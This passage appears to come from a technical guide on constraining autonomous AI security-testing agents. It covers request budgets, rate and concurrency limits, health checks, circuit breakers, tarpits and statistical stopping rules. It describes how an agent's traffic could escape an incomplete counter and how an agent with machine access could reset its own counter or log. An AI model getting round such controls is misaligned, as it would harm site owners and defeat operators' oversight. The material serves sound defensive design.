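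A test is guaranteed to send a site at most 1,000 requests only if every request passes through the counter. Suppose the operator connects the counter to the browser and the main scanner but forgets a smaller tool that can also fetch pages. At 500 requests a minute, that tool could send 5,000 in ten minutes while the recorded total stayed at 380.

A control can work as designed and still be incomplete in this way. *VAST* prevents its practice servers from connecting to outside machines with a check inside Python, the programming language many of them use. The paper acknowledges that this is not a firewall in the operating system. A program written in another language would not run the check. Similarly, a request counter inside an agent's Python code would miss requests sent by a scanner written in C.

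The operator can close these gaps with a firewall that blocks every outgoing connection from the testing machine except those to a proxy that counts requests. Cloudflare similarly recommends enforcement both in the software that handles tool calls and in the network. An ordinary firewall can't count the requests itself, because most web traffic is encrypted and a single encrypted connection can carry thousands of them. The proxy can count them if it decrypts the traffic, which works only with tools that accept the proxy's security certificate. The operator has to leave out any tool that doesn't.

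The agent must also be unable to change the counter, its settings or its log. If the agent can run commands on the machine that stores the total, it could reset the total with one command. Running the mediator on a separate machine, with passwords the agent does not have, reduces this risk. Starting at Tier 2, APTS requires products to treat the "Agent Runtime as an Untrusted Component" and to isolate the audit trail from that runtime.

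Even a well-isolated counter can contain errors. Noumi and colleagues suggest that a mediator is small enough for a machine-checked proof that it behaves correctly, which would be a much stronger assurance than anyone can give for a language model, but they have not produced such a proof. A proxy that decrypts traffic and interprets web requests would also add a good deal of code to check.

A simpler check, before the test begins, is to run every tool against a server that the operator controls and compare the server's log with the counter. If opening one page adds 60 entries to the log but only one to the counter, the counter is missing requests. The site's owner can make the same comparison after the test if the agent's traffic comes from a known address. The operator should repeat the check after every update, since a new version of a tool may connect to the network differently. From Tier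 2, APTS requires "Safety Control Regression Testing After Platform Updates".

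## Limits on speed and load

An operator needs both a request budget, which limits the total number of requests, and a rate limit, which limits how fast the agent sends them. At 100 requests a second, an agent would use up a budget of 5,000 in 50 seconds, or send 60,000 requests in ten minutes if it had no budget. With a limit of five a second, the same budget lasts at least 16 minutes and 40 seconds, which gives somebody time to notice a problem and stop the test.

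The Cloud Security Alliance lists strict rate limiting among the controls that software must enforce. OWASP's standard requires it at Tier 1 in APTS-SC-004, "Rate Limiting, Bandwidth, and Payload Constraints".

### The token bucket

A rule such as "600 requests a minute" can allow 1,200 requests in two seconds if the software starts a new count every minute. An agent can send 600 requests in the last second of one minute and 600 more in the first second of the next.

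The token bucket, a common algorithm for rate limits, avoids this. The bucket holds permits, which programmers call tokens (they have nothing to do with the tokens of text that a language model reads). New tokens arrive at a steady rate until the bucket is full, and any that do not fit are lost. Each request uses one token, and if the bucket is empty, the request waits. If the bucket holds B tokens and gains r per second, the number of requests in any period of t seconds is at most:

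B + r × t

BriteCore SDK's *Rate Limiting*, the documentation of a programming kit for insurance software, gives defaults of ten requests per second and a burst size of 20. A token bucket with those settings would handle a testing agent's browser like this:

| Time | What happens | Requests sent | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The browser needs 30 files to show a page | 20 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 s | The other ten leave one by one as tokens arrive | 10 | 0 |
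| 1 to 6 s | The model reads the page; 50 tokens arrive and 30 are lost | 0 | 20 |
| 6 s | The agent sends five more requests | 5 | 15 |

These settings allow at most 620 requests in a minute, so a budget of 5,000 would last at least 498 seconds. A one-token bucket would spread the traffic more evenly, but the same page would take 2.9 seconds to request in full. All the agents in a test need to share one bucket, as they share one request counter, because 20 separate buckets would allow 200 requests a second.

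### Requests in progress

A rate limit controls how often requests start, but not how many the site is processing at once. On average, that number is the rate multiplied by the response time. At ten requests a second and 0.2 seconds per response, two are in progress. If the site slows down and each response takes ten seconds, 100 are in progress, although the agent is sending no faster. Each request uses memory and perhaps a database connection, which can slow the site further.

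A concurrency limit caps the number of requests in progress at once. With a cap of five, an agent can send up to 25 requests a second when each response takes 0.2 seconds, but only one every two seconds when each takes ten seconds. The agent therefore slows down with the site, without anyone having to detect the problem. A concurrency limit can't replace the rate limit, though, because a site that responds in 10 milliseconds could still receive 500 requests a second.

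Both limits can depend on how much damage an action might do. OWASP's *Safety Controls* implementation guide advises operators to define four or five impact tiers and to classify each technique before the agent uses it. An operator might then allow 50 connections and 100 requests a second for low-impact actions, but 5 connections and 10 requests a second for critical ones. In both cases, the rate limit restricts the agent when the site responds in less than half a second, and the connection limit does when responses take longer. This assumes that each connection carries one request at a time. Many web connections can carry several at once, so it is safer for the mediator to count requests in progress instead of connections.

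No such pair of numbers suits every site. A large shop may not notice 100 requests a second, while a small firm's invoice server could fail at that rate. OWASP calls its guide "informative, not normative" and its default values "suggested starting points". Where the guide differs from the requirements, the requirements apply. A vendor that has copied a default still has to show that it suits the site, so a buyer should ask for the actual settings and the measurements behind them. Because the standard is at an early version and may change, a contract can also name the version it relies on, which in OWASP's format would be written as APTS-v0.1.0-SC-004.

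### Cheap and expensive requests

Sending a cached page, which the server has already prepared, might take a millisecond of processor time. Searching every invoice in a database might take 100 milliseconds. At 100 requests a second, the cached page would occupy a tenth of one processor core and the search ten cores.

Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, objects to request counts in general because they measure how often something happens but not what each request sets off. Its example is GraphQL, a query language that lets a client put many operations into one request. An ordinary rate limit would count a request containing hundreds of changes to the data as a single request.

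One remedy is to require more tokens for requests that take more work to serve. If a cached page uses one token and a search uses 100, a bucket that gains 100 tokens a second allows 100 cached pages or one search per second. The bucket must have room for at least 100 tokens, or the search could never run.

The mediator has to estimate how much load a request will put on the server before sending it. It can count the operations inside a GraphQL request, but a testing agent often visits pages whose load nobody has measured. A cautious operator would start with a high estimate for unfamiliar pages and lower it as response times come in. The concurrency limit also helps, because requests that put a heavy load on the server are usually slow.

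Request size matters as well as processing time. Ten 50-megabyte uploads a second amount to 500 megabytes a second, which could fill a site's network connection even though the request rate is low. This is a good reason for APTS-SC-004 to cover bandwidth and payloads (the content requests carry) alongside the rate.

### Backing off

A site can tell a client to slow down by returning status code 429, "Too Many Requests". arc42's *Rate limiting*, a page from a software architecture project, cites the internet standard RFC 6585 as the definition of this code. The response may include a Retry-After field, which gives the number of seconds to wait or the time when the client may try again.

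The mediator should pause every agent sending requests to the site, because any agent left running would keep up the load. If there is no Retry-After field, the mediator can use exponential backoff, which doubles the wait after each refusal. Waits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds add up to 31 seconds over five attempts. Adding a small random time to each wait keeps 20 paused agents from all returning at the same moment. A fixed pause is simpler, and the BriteCore kit's example settings use 60 seconds.

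Waiting also preserves the request budget. An agent that kept sending ten requests a second through a one-minute block would use 600 of a 1,000-request budget on refusals. But a mediator that accepted any Retry-After value could leave an agent idle for a day because of one faulty or hostile response. The mediator can instead set a maximum wait and, if the Retry-After value exceeds it, end the test and alert a person rather than resume early.

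Some products let the user decide whether the agent obeys 429 responses and Retry-After. *pentest-ai* (2026), the documentation of an open-source testing agent, describes a setting for this that was added in May 2026. The setting is off by default, whereas a spending cap of ten dollars applies by default when the agent runs with its own connection to a model. OWASP requires "Rate Limiting, Adaptive Backoff, and Production Impact Controls" from Tier 2, under APTS-SE-019.

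The only legitimate reason to continue after a 429 ("Too Many Requests") response is to test whether the site's rate limit works. The owner can approve that as a separate check limited to a small number of requests, but it does not justify ignoring refusals during the rest of the test.

### Limits set by the host

An owner who rents space on another company's servers cannot give permission to overload them. The *Penetration testing* page of WordPress VIP, which hosts WordPress sites, forbids both real and simulated denial-of-service attacks, which try to make a system unavailable. The company blocks requests it judges harmful to the platform, for example when too many arrive per second. It does not exempt a tester's IP address, because the same limits protect every site it hosts.

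WordPress VIP also publishes a limit of ten requests a minute for XML-RPC, an older interface through which other programs control a WordPress site. Exceeding the limit leads to a one-hour block. An agent sending ten requests a second would exceed it in just over a second.

Copying the published figure into a token bucket would not prevent this, because a bucket that holds ten tokens and gains ten a minute allows up to 20 requests in its first minute. A bucket that holds five and gains five a minute allows at most ten requests in any minute, though 100 requests would take at least 19 minutes. The mediator would need this smaller bucket for XML-RPC in addition to its general bucket.

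The British Ministry of Justice runs a shared platform for its own applications. Its *Security Testing and ITHC* page requires that tests with unusually high load neither affect other teams on the platform nor break the cloud provider's rules. A limit based only on what the tested application can handle could be too high for such a platform.

### Health checks

Speed limits are based on an estimate of how much load the site can handle. The estimate may be wrong, so a health check tests it during the run. The operator measures how an ordinary page responds before the test, and the mediator then requests the same page at regular intervals. OWASP requires "Health Check Monitoring, Threshold Adjustment, and Automatic Halt" (APTS-SC-010) at Tier 1 and "Condition-Based Automated Termination" (APTS-SC-011) from Tier 2.

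On the invoice site, with a normal response time of 300 milliseconds, an operator might choose these settings:

- Check the site every 30 to 60 seconds.
- Slow the test and alert a person when the response time exceeds 200% of the baseline, which here means 600 milliseconds.
- End the test when more than 10% of ordinary requests fail for 60 seconds.

The interval between checks has to be short enough for the agent's request rate. At 100 requests a second with a check every minute, an agent sends 6,000 requests between checks, so it could use up a budget of 5,000 before the first check. At ten requests a second with a check every 30 seconds, it sends 300 between checks. The agent also keeps sending requests if it waits a full minute to confirm a high error rate, so it should slow down as soon as errors start to rise.

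The check should load a page that requires a small database query, because a cached page may load quickly while the database behind it is failing. The agent's own test traffic is a poor source for the error rate, because many probes are meant to produce errors. But a check every 30 seconds gives only two or three measurements a minute, so one failure would push the error rate above 10%. The owner's monitoring of real visitors gives a better figure if the site has enough of them. On a test copy without visitors, the mediator could check more often after the first failure.

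Health checks are also requests. One every 30 seconds for eight hours comes to 960, nearly all of a 1,000-request budget, so the operator should set aside a separate allowance for them.

A target can slow down for reasons unrelated to the agent. An online shop may respond at half its normal speed every evening, so comparing it with a fixed morning baseline would stop harmless tests. The operator can measure separate baselines for different hours, but when the cause of a slowdown is unclear, stopping a harmless test is usually a less serious mistake than continuing a harmful one. *Safety Framework for Autonomous Offensive Security Agents*, from the security-testing company Sprocket Security, also favors stopping. Its limits on budget, elapsed time, the rate of findings and the target's health end a run unconditionally, as a last resort when other controls have failed.

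### The circuit breaker

Ending the whole test is an excessive response to a two-minute fault. A circuit breaker is software that suspends traffic after repeated failures and restores it only after a successful trial. OWASP requires a "Network-Level Circuit Breaker" from Tier 2, under APTS-SC-012. The following example, with invented settings, shows how one could work on the invoice site.

1. **Suspend.** Five ordinary requests in a row fail, and the breaker blocks all further test traffic.
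2. **Cool down.** Nothing goes to the site for two minutes, so that it can finish or abandon the work it has already accepted.
3. **Probe.** The breaker lets one harmless request through. If that fails, it waits another four minutes before the next.
4. **Resume.** If the probe succeeds, testing restarts at a quarter of the earlier rate and speeds up only while the site stays healthy.

Step 2 is necessary because blocking new requests does not cancel those already running. A database may continue a long search after the agent has disconnected. If the concurrency limit is five, at most five such requests can still be running when the breaker trips, compared with up to 50 under a limit of 50.

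If a particular request crashed the server, an agent that resumes automatically after the pause may repeat the request and crash the server again, even at a slower rate. The circuit breaker should therefore stop the agent from repeating its last actions before the failure until a person has reviewed them, and it should end the test after a set number of suspensions, for example three. It should also cover every address that depends on the same database, because otherwise the agent may move its traffic to another site that uses it.

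The limiter can also fail. arc42 suggests a drill in which engineers make the shared store of counters unavailable for at least 30 seconds and check that high-risk parts of a service switch to a protective mode. For a testing agent, the natural protective mode is to send nothing, because a mediator that has lost its counts cannot check whether the next request is within the limits.

### Tarpits

A tarpit is a defence that wastes an automated visitor's resources with endless or deliberately slow pages. The two kinds use up different resources.

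A site that generates endless pages can use up an agent's request budget. If decoys took up the same share of requests as they did of distinct pages in the tests by Zeng and colleagues, an agent with a budget of 1,000 requests would have about 70 left for the real site. An ordinary calendar can accidentally have the same effect if every page links to the next month.

A server can stall a test by sending pages very slowly, a technique known as a tarpit. If the server sends one character every ten seconds, a timeout that restarts whenever data arrives will never end the request. With a concurrency limit of five, five such pages would halt the test. A deadline for the complete response prevents this, but with a 30-second deadline and five requests at a time, 1,000 slow pages would still take 100 minutes. Because a tarpit uses few requests for the time it takes, the operator needs a limit on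 total time as well as a request budget.

OWASP's APTS-MR-014 requires "Resource Exhaustion and Tarpit Attack Prevention" from Tier 2. One defence is to cap the requests for each group of similar pages. With a cap of 50, a calendar could use only 5% of a 1,000-request budget. But if the software treats all invoice pages as one group, it would also skip the fifty-first invoice, which might be the only one with a weakness. The agent's report should mark the group as cut short, so that the owner can raise the cap for invoices but not for the calendar.

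Slow pages can also make a site look overloaded and trip the circuit breaker. A health check that loads an ordinary page helps to distinguish the two, because a real overload will usually slow that page as well. If the ordinary page still loads in 300 milliseconds, the mediator can block the slow area and let the agent continue elsewhere.

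## Calculating a request budget

A mediator can hold an agent to exactly 1,000 requests whether or not that limit is sensible. If the budget is too small, the agent misses weaknesses it could have found, and if it is too large, the site receives extra traffic that is unlikely to reveal anything. A short calculation can help balance these risks, although its inputs are mostly estimates.

### The value of one more request

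Let X be the number of requests the agent needs to find a particular weakness, v the value of finding it, and c the cost of one request. Nobody knows X before the test. With a budget of N requests, the agent succeeds if X is at most N. It sends X requests if it succeeds and N if it fails, which is the smaller of the two numbers in either case, or min(X, N). The average net value of the budget is:

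U(N) = v · P(X ≤ N) − c · E[min(X, N)]

P stands for probability and E for the average over all the ways the run could go.

To find the best N, compare a budget of N with a budget of N − 1. The extra request makes a difference only if the first N − 1 have all failed, which has probability P(X ≥ N). The agent then pays c for it, and gains v if it succeeds:

U(N) − U(N − 1) = v · P(X = N) − c · P(X ≥ N)

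Now divide both terms by P(X ≥ N). The first becomes v times the chance that request N succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. Call that chance h(N). The extra request is worth sending as long as:

h(N) > c/v

If h(N) starts above c/v and later falls below it, the best budget is the value of N at which h(N) crosses c/v. For example, if a finding is worth 500 times the cost of a request, the agent should stop once its next request has less than a 1 in 500 chance of succeeding.

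The cost c must include computing, the extra load on the site and the risk of damaging the site. For example, a firm might value a finding at $200 and put computing at $0.05 per request and the extra load at another $0.05. If it estimates that one request in 100,000 will cause a fault that costs $30,000 to repair, that risk adds $0.30 per request. The total is $0.40, so v/c is 500. If the firm counted only computing, v/c would be 4,000.

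Published figures tend to cover only some costs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares attacking and defending security agents by cost, includes model charges and paid lookups in outside databases but leaves out infrastructure, storage and analysts' review time. The lookups ranged from $0.005 for a web search to $1.29 for a domain's ownership history. If requests to the target differ this much in cost, the operator can give them different weights, as a token bucket does, and let N count weighted requests.

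### Findings with a long tail

Many security tools usually finish quickly but occasionally run almost without end. Noumi and colleagues model the running time of such a tool with a Pareto distribution, a standard description of quantities in which a few cases are enormously larger than the rest. Applied to requests, it has this form:

P(X > x) = (m/x)ᵃ, for x of at least m

Here m is the smallest number of requests a finding can take, and a is the shape of the tail. A smaller a means more very long searches. For this distribution, h(x) is very nearly a/x, so the chance of success on the next request keeps falling as failures accumulate. Setting a/N equal to c/v gives the best budget:

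N = a · v/c

With a = 0.8 and v/c = 500, N is 400. At that point the next request has a chance of 0.8/400, or 1 in 500. The minimum m has dropped out of the formula, although it still affects how much the budget is worth. With m = 10, different budgets compare as follows:

| Budget | Chance of finding the weakness | Average requests sent | Net value, in request costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84.2% | 39 | 382 |
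| 200 | 90.9% | 51 | 403 |
| 400 | 94.8% | 65 | 409 |
| 800 | 97.0% | 80 | 405 |
| 1,600 | 98.3% | 98 | 393 |

Halving or doubling the best budget loses less than 2% of the net value, so a rough estimate of a is good enough. Noumi and colleagues conclude that a cap that is too generous loses much less than one that is too tight. The table shows a difference in the same direction, with a loss of about 7% at a quarter of the best budget and about 4% at four times the best budget. But these are averages over many runs. At four times the best budget, a run that never succeeds sends the site 1,600 requests instead of 400, so an owner mainly worried about bad runs has reason to choose the smaller budget.

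If the tail has a shape parameter of 1 or less, the number of requests has no finite average without a cap. The average keeps growing as the cap rises, without levelling off. This is the paper's main argument for limiting such tools, and the money saved is secondary.

Converting the formula from minutes to requests also changes the meaning of v. In the original, v is the value of a completed tool run, whether or not it finds anything, while here it is the value of a finding. The shape therefore has to come from new data. The paper offers no measurements of its own for the shape and advises operators to estimate it separately for each tool.

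Research on fuzzing, which tests a program with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, gives some indirect support for the general pattern. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites earlier work in which the amount of code reached in a long campaign grew logarithmically. Under logarithmic growth, every doubling of the inputs adds the same amount of new code, so the yield of the next input is inversely proportional to the number already sent, as with a/N. But reaching new code is only a step towards finding a weakness, and an agent sends web requests much more slowly and deliberately than a fuzzer sends inputs.

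An operator can estimate a from earlier runs against practice sites known to have the weakness. For each run, the operator divides the number of requests by m and takes the natural logarithm. The estimate is the number of successes divided by the sum of these logarithms. For example, suppose four runs succeeded after 12, 15, 20 and 40 requests, and a fifth stopped at 100 without success. With m = 10, the logarithms add up to 4.97, so the estimate is 4/4.97, or about 0.8. Leaving out the failed run would raise the estimate to 1.5 and the budget from 400 to 750, so an operator who records only successes will set budgets too high. With only five runs, the estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is about 0.4, and one standard error either side gives budgets from 200 to 600 requests.

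### When the chance of success does not fall

The rule depends on h(N) falling below the threshold as requests fail, which can't happen if every request has the same chance of success. With v/c = 500 and a constant 1% chance, each request is worth five times its cost, even after a thousand failures. With a constant 0.1% chance, no request is worth sending. The best budget is therefore either unlimited or zero, and any limit in between needs another basis, such as how much traffic the site can handle.

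The threshold also causes problems for multi-step attacks, because their early requests cannot succeed by themselves. For example, an agent might need 60 requests to register an account, place an order and upload a document before it can reach a weakness. Each of the next 50 requests has a 2% chance of revealing the weakness, and after those the agent has nothing left to try. Because h(N) is zero for the first 60 requests, an operator who applied the threshold mechanically would stop the agent before it began.

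Comparing the net value of whole budgets avoids this problem. With 110 requests, the agent succeeds 63.6% of the time and sends 92 requests on average. At v/c = 500, the net value is about 226 request costs, so the attempt is worth making. At v/c = 100, the same budget loses about 28 request costs. The chance of success on each of the last 50 requests still exceeds the 1% threshold, but their combined net gain is less than the cost of the preparation.

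The answer at v/c = 100 changes if the agent has already made the 60 preparatory requests, because those cannot be undone and the remaining 50 have a positive net value of about 32. Whoever decides whether to extend a test should therefore weigh only the cost of the further requests and what they might find.

### When the weakness may not exist

A steady 1% chance leads to a quite different answer if the weakness may not be there at all, because each failure then makes its existence less likely. Before testing whether one customer can read another's invoices, a tester might put the probability of that weakness at 0.3. If it exists, each request has a chance of 0.01 of revealing it. After n failures, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it exists:

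q(n) = 0.3 × 0.99ⁿ / (0.3 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.7)

The next request succeeds with probability 0.01 × q(n). If v/c is 1,000, the threshold is 0.001, and the agent should stop when q(n) falls to 0.1. This happens when 0.99ⁿ = 0.07/0.27, which gives n ≈ 134.3. The 135th request is therefore the last one worth sending, so the budget is 135.

| Failed requests | Probability that the weakness exists | Chance that the next request succeeds |
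|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 0.300% |
| 50 | 20.6% | 0.206% |
| 100 | 13.6% | 0.136% |
| 135 | 9.9% | 0.099% |

When the agent stops, there is still roughly a 10% probability that the weakness exists. With this budget, the agent would miss the weakness on about 26% of the sites that have it. A report should therefore state that the agent found nothing in 135 requests, without claiming that the site is safe, because the stopping rule only determines when further searching is no longer worthwhile.

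The budget is sensitive to the prior probability that the weakness exists. A prior of 0.5 gives a budget of 219 requests, and a prior of 0.2 gives 81. At 0.1 or below, the check isn't worth starting. A weakness that is harder to find does not always justify a larger budget. If each request has a 0.02 chance of finding a weakness that is present, the agent should stop sooner, after 104 failures, because repeated failure is stronger evidence that the weakness is absent. If the chance is 0.005, the budget also falls, to 108, because each request achieves less.

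These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. An agent that repeats nearly the same request 135 times learns little more than it did from the first, and its budget calculation would make the weakness seem far less likely than it is.

An operator can use the same reasoning to divide a limited number of requests between checks. If a second check has a prior of 0.2 and is otherwise identical to the first, the two would ideally get 135 and 81 requests, 216 in all. If only 150 are available, the operator should raise the threshold for both checks until the total fits, which gives the first 102 requests and the second 48. If all of those requests fail, each weakness still has about a 13% chance of existing, so moving a request from one check to the other would gain nothing.

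### Sizing the test of the invoice site

Few operators have reliable values for v, c and the prior probability of every weakness. They can still set a defensible budget by counting the work, trying a sample of it and checking the result against what the site and the reviewers can handle. For the invoice site, the procedure could go as follows, using invented figures.

1. **Count the work.** The site has 20 endpoints, the addresses at which it accepts requests. There are three roles (visitor, customer and administrator) and five kinds of check, which makes 300 combinations. Sixty make no sense, such as testing whether an administrator can see a page meant for administrators, so 240 remain.
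2. **Run a pilot.** After 100 requests to map the site, the agent carries out 40 of the combinations, chosen at random. They take 200 requests, an average of five, and produce two candidate findings.
3. **Estimate the need.** At five requests each, 240 combinations take 1,200. Mapping takes 100, and reproducing candidates and cleaning up take 50 each, for a total of 1,400.
4. **Find what the site can bear.** The owner accepts one request every ten seconds during a four-hour window, or 1,440.
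5. **Find what reviewers can handle.** They have time for ten candidates. At one candidate per 100 requests, that allows 1,000.
6. **Take the lowest.** The budget is 1,000 requests.

After mapping, reproduction and cleanup, 800 requests are left for checks, enough for about 160 of the 240 combinations. The operator should put the most important combinations first and list the other 80 as untested. Narrowing the scope openly is better than letting the agent run out of requests partway through.

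The pilot gives only a rough guide. Two candidates in 200 requests are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 28 to one in 830, so the figure for reviewers could be far off. A sample of 40 can also easily miss the rare combination that takes hundreds of requests, so each check needs its own ceiling, which the stopping rule can supply. The total should not be the sum of these ceilings, because most checks finish after a handful of requests, while 240 checks with a ceiling of 135 would come to 32,400.

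AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives similar advice to customers of its testing agent. Its *Pricing and billing* page states that no precise estimate is possible before a test, partly because the agent adapts its plan as it explores. The page recommends using earlier runs of the same configuration as a baseline. Customers can reduce the work by targeting particular addresses instead of a whole domain, or by selecting fewer types of risk.

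Each phase's share of the budget should also depend on how much work it needs. In *STADS*, a statistical framework for software testing, Böhme (2018) criticises Google's fuzzing service for giving more than 50 projects roughly the same time each. Some campaigns stopped making progress after a few hours, while others were still progressing days later. According to its *Budget Management* documentation, the testing agent pwnkit allows 8 to 12 turns for discovery, up to 15 for verification, and 20, 40 or 100 for the attack stage, depending on the depth the user selects.

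The operator can release the budget in instalments. On the invoice site, the first 300 requests would cover mapping and the pilot, two further instalments of 300 would cover the remaining checks, and the mediator would keep the last 100 for reproduction and cleanup. Each extension needs a written reason that names the untested area, the evidence for continuing and the number of requests, such as "The file upload accepts two unexpected formats; 12 checks remain, about 60 requests." "The agent had not finished" is insufficient because it would also be true of a stuck agent. Written reasons also make it harder for a test to grow to several times its planned size through small, unexamined additions. An extension beyond the agreed 1,000 requests needs the owner's consent.

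pwnkit prompts the model to review its progress at 30%, 50%, 70% and 85% of its turns. At 50%, for instance, the model is told to list every approach it has tried and the result of each. These prompts enforce nothing, but the list would be a useful draft of the written reason.

### The chance of seeing something new

Whoever approves an extension would like to know how likely further requests are to find anything new. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on the same question during the Second World War, while trying to read German naval messages. Operators chose part of each message's key from a book of three-letter groups, and chose some groups much more often than others. The codebreakers wanted to know the probability that the next message would use a group they had never seen. The *When To Stop Fuzzing* chapter of *The Fuzzing Book* explains their method.

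Their estimate, which Good published in 1953, is simple. If n messages have come in and f₁ groups have appeared exactly once, the probability that the next group is new is about:

f₁ / n

In the chapter's simulation, 2,000 messages contained 1,009 different groups, of which 802 appeared once. The estimated share of later messages that will use a group absent from the first 2,000 is therefore 802/2,000, or 0.401. The measured share over the next 1,000 simulated messages was 0.412. The method works because groups seen exactly once are rare and unseen groups are probably rarer still, so if a sample contains many rare groups, there are likely to be many more outside it.

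Böhme brought the Good–Turing estimate to fuzzing from ecology, where biologists use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. An input corresponds to a captured animal, and the program's behavior on that input, such as the path it takes through the code, corresponds to the species. If every new vulnerability appears as a new species, the chance of finding one on the next input cannot exceed the chance of finding any new species. The estimate is then an upper bound on the risk that remains when a campaign has found no vulnerabilities. A client could ask for a bound of one in 100 million, and the tester could estimate how many more inputs are needed to reach it.

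The mediator can make the same count on the invoice site if it sorts responses into kinds, for example by page and status code. If 12 kinds have appeared exactly once after 200 requests, the next request has about a 6% chance of producing a new kind. This bound is far above a threshold of 1 in 500, so it gives no reason to stop. After 1,000 requests, the bound would reach the threshold if two kinds had appeared exactly once.

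The bound holds only if the sorting separates weaknesses from ordinary behaviour. When customer A opens customer B's invoice, the response is an invoice page with a success status code, just as it is for A's own invoice. Sorting by page and status alone would group the most serious finding of the test with ordinary responses. The sorting would also have to record whose data the page contains.

Even a correct estimate applies only to a tester of the same kind. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the guarantee to an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a tool of similar or lower efficiency. For example, a low estimate from an agent that never tries file uploads does not apply to an attacker who does.

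### How adaptive testing biases the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every draw comes from the same distribution and is independent of earlier draws. Modern fuzzers break this assumption by design. A greybox fuzzer keeps each input that reaches new code and alters it to generate more inputs, so every discovery changes what the fuzzer is likely to reach next. Researchers call the resulting error adaptive bias.

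Böhme (2018) ran a greybox fuzzer on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that estimator bias was reasonably low and shrank as the campaigns went on. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk. This happens because the probability of discovering a given error rises during a greybox campaign, while the estimate reflects the earlier period when that probability was lower. An engineer who trusted the estimate might stop a campaign that should run orders of magnitude longer given the true risk.

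The estimate can also be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025) point out in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that it counts new pieces of code, although one input can reach many pieces at once. In their example, four pieces have appeared exactly once after 99 runs, giving an estimate of 0.04. The 100th run enters a long, unvisited part of the program, which raises the count to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, an impossible probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one piece that has appeared exactly once. There are three such runs, so the corrected estimate is 0.03. On eight benchmark programs, the corrected estimate's median error was a fifth of the original's, and a tester who relied on the original to decide when to stop would have wasted seven times as much time as one who used the correction.

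A browser has the same effect on a website, because loading one unfamiliar page can also load many files, each counted as seen once. An operator should count the page and its files as one discovery.

Getting stuck is probably the more dangerous source of bias for a testing agent. In the earlier example, 12 kinds of response had been seen once after 200 requests. If the agent then repeats one familiar request 800 times, the estimate drops from 12/200 (6%) to 12/1,000 (1.2%), although the agent has learned nothing more about the site. An operator who took the lower figure as a sign of thoroughness would be rewarding the agent for repeating itself.

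*Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for predicting the rate of new discoveries in a fuzzing campaign. The method takes short stretches of the campaign, within which the fuzzer's behaviour changes little, and shuffles each one so that the order of discovery no longer matters. It then fits a line to the estimates from many such stretches and extends it to predict later rates. On four of five programs, its error was at least ten times smaller than the existing method's. A tester could use such a forecast with a simple stopping rule, such as ending a campaign when it reaches fewer than ten new branches of code in 15 minutes.

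Another proposal is to wait until the number of things seen once equals the number seen twice, on the theory that feedback has little influence by then. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) set out a plan to test this against purely random fuzzers and against artificial programs with a known amount of reachable code. They leave open whether adaptive bias shrinks steadily, levels off or grows again.

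All of these results come from fuzzers, which can try thousands of inputs a second. An agent with 1,000 requests produces a far smaller sample, and its choices depend on earlier responses in much less regular ways. The estimate is worth having because it takes almost no computation to get from the mediator's log. But a low value should end a test only if the list of untested combinations is also short. Computing the estimate separately for each check, over recent requests only, would at least keep a loop in one area from lowering the estimate for the others.

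### Published caps in minutes, turns and task hours

Commercial products seldom state their limits in requests. Noumi and colleagues publish the configuration of Inspectra, which limits time and turns:

| Part of Inspectra | Time limit | Turn limit |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator, which directs the other agents | 180 minutes for the whole scan | 50 |
| Gathering information about the target | 30 minutes | 60 |
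| Reconnaissance, each of six classes of weakness | 30 minutes | 60 |
| Exploitation, each of five classes | 30 minutes | 15 |
| Attacks on an AI model inside the product | 40 minutes | 60 |
| Writing the report | 30 minutes | 40 |
| Repair and repeat verification | none listed | 100 |
| All tools in one session | 60 minutes | none listed |

If the phases ran one after another and each reached its limit, they would take 430 minutes, but the whole scan is allowed only 180. They fit only because some agents work in parallel and most finish early. The individual limits cap how long a stuck phase can run, and they can't be added together to plan the whole scan.

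The paper also uses its formula to illustrate the 30-minute limit on Inspectra's SQL injection tool. If a completed run is worth as much as 60 minutes of running time, as the paper assumes, 30 minutes is the best cap only when the tail's shape parameter is 0.5. The paper does not claim to have measured that parameter, so the 30-minute limit is best read as a reasonable engineering choice that is consistent with the formula.

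AWS bills its agent by the task hour, which is one hour of active work by the agent on one task. Hours are added up across parallel tasks, so ten tasks running side by side for two hours use 20 task hours. On 19 August 2026, AWS (2026) announced an optional limit for each test, which can be a preset such as 20 or 30 hours or a custom value. When a test reaches its limit, it stops and its findings are kept. A test without a limit runs to completion, according to the documentation for the setting from Pulumi, a company that makes tools for managing cloud services.

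A stuck test will run until it reaches the maximum, so a higher maximum makes it cost more. AWS tells customers that a higher maximum costs nothing extra unless the test needs the time, but this is true only of tests that finish by themselves.

None of these figures determines the number of requests. If all of Inspectra's tools shared a token bucket that holds 20 permits and gains ten a second, 60 minutes of tool time would allow up to 36,020 requests. If each AWS task could send ten requests a second, 20 task hours would allow 720,000.

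If only a rate limit keeps a 60-minute test within 1,000 requests, the agent can send at most one request every 3.6 seconds, even when the site could easily handle more.

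## What larger budgets have achieved in experiments

A larger budget helps only when an agent finds something after the smaller budget would have run out. Experiments differ on how often this happens, partly because their tasks were selected in different ways. They also limited minutes, dollars, turns or tool calls more often than requests, so an owner can't take a request budget directly from their results.

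### Longer attempts at unsolved tasks

In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 132 business-logic vulnerabilities from real open-source software. In such a vulnerability, each request looks ordinary but the outcome breaks one of the application's rules. The invoice site would have one if customer A could open customer B's invoice. They renamed the software and removed other identifying details to make it harder for a model to recall a published weakness.

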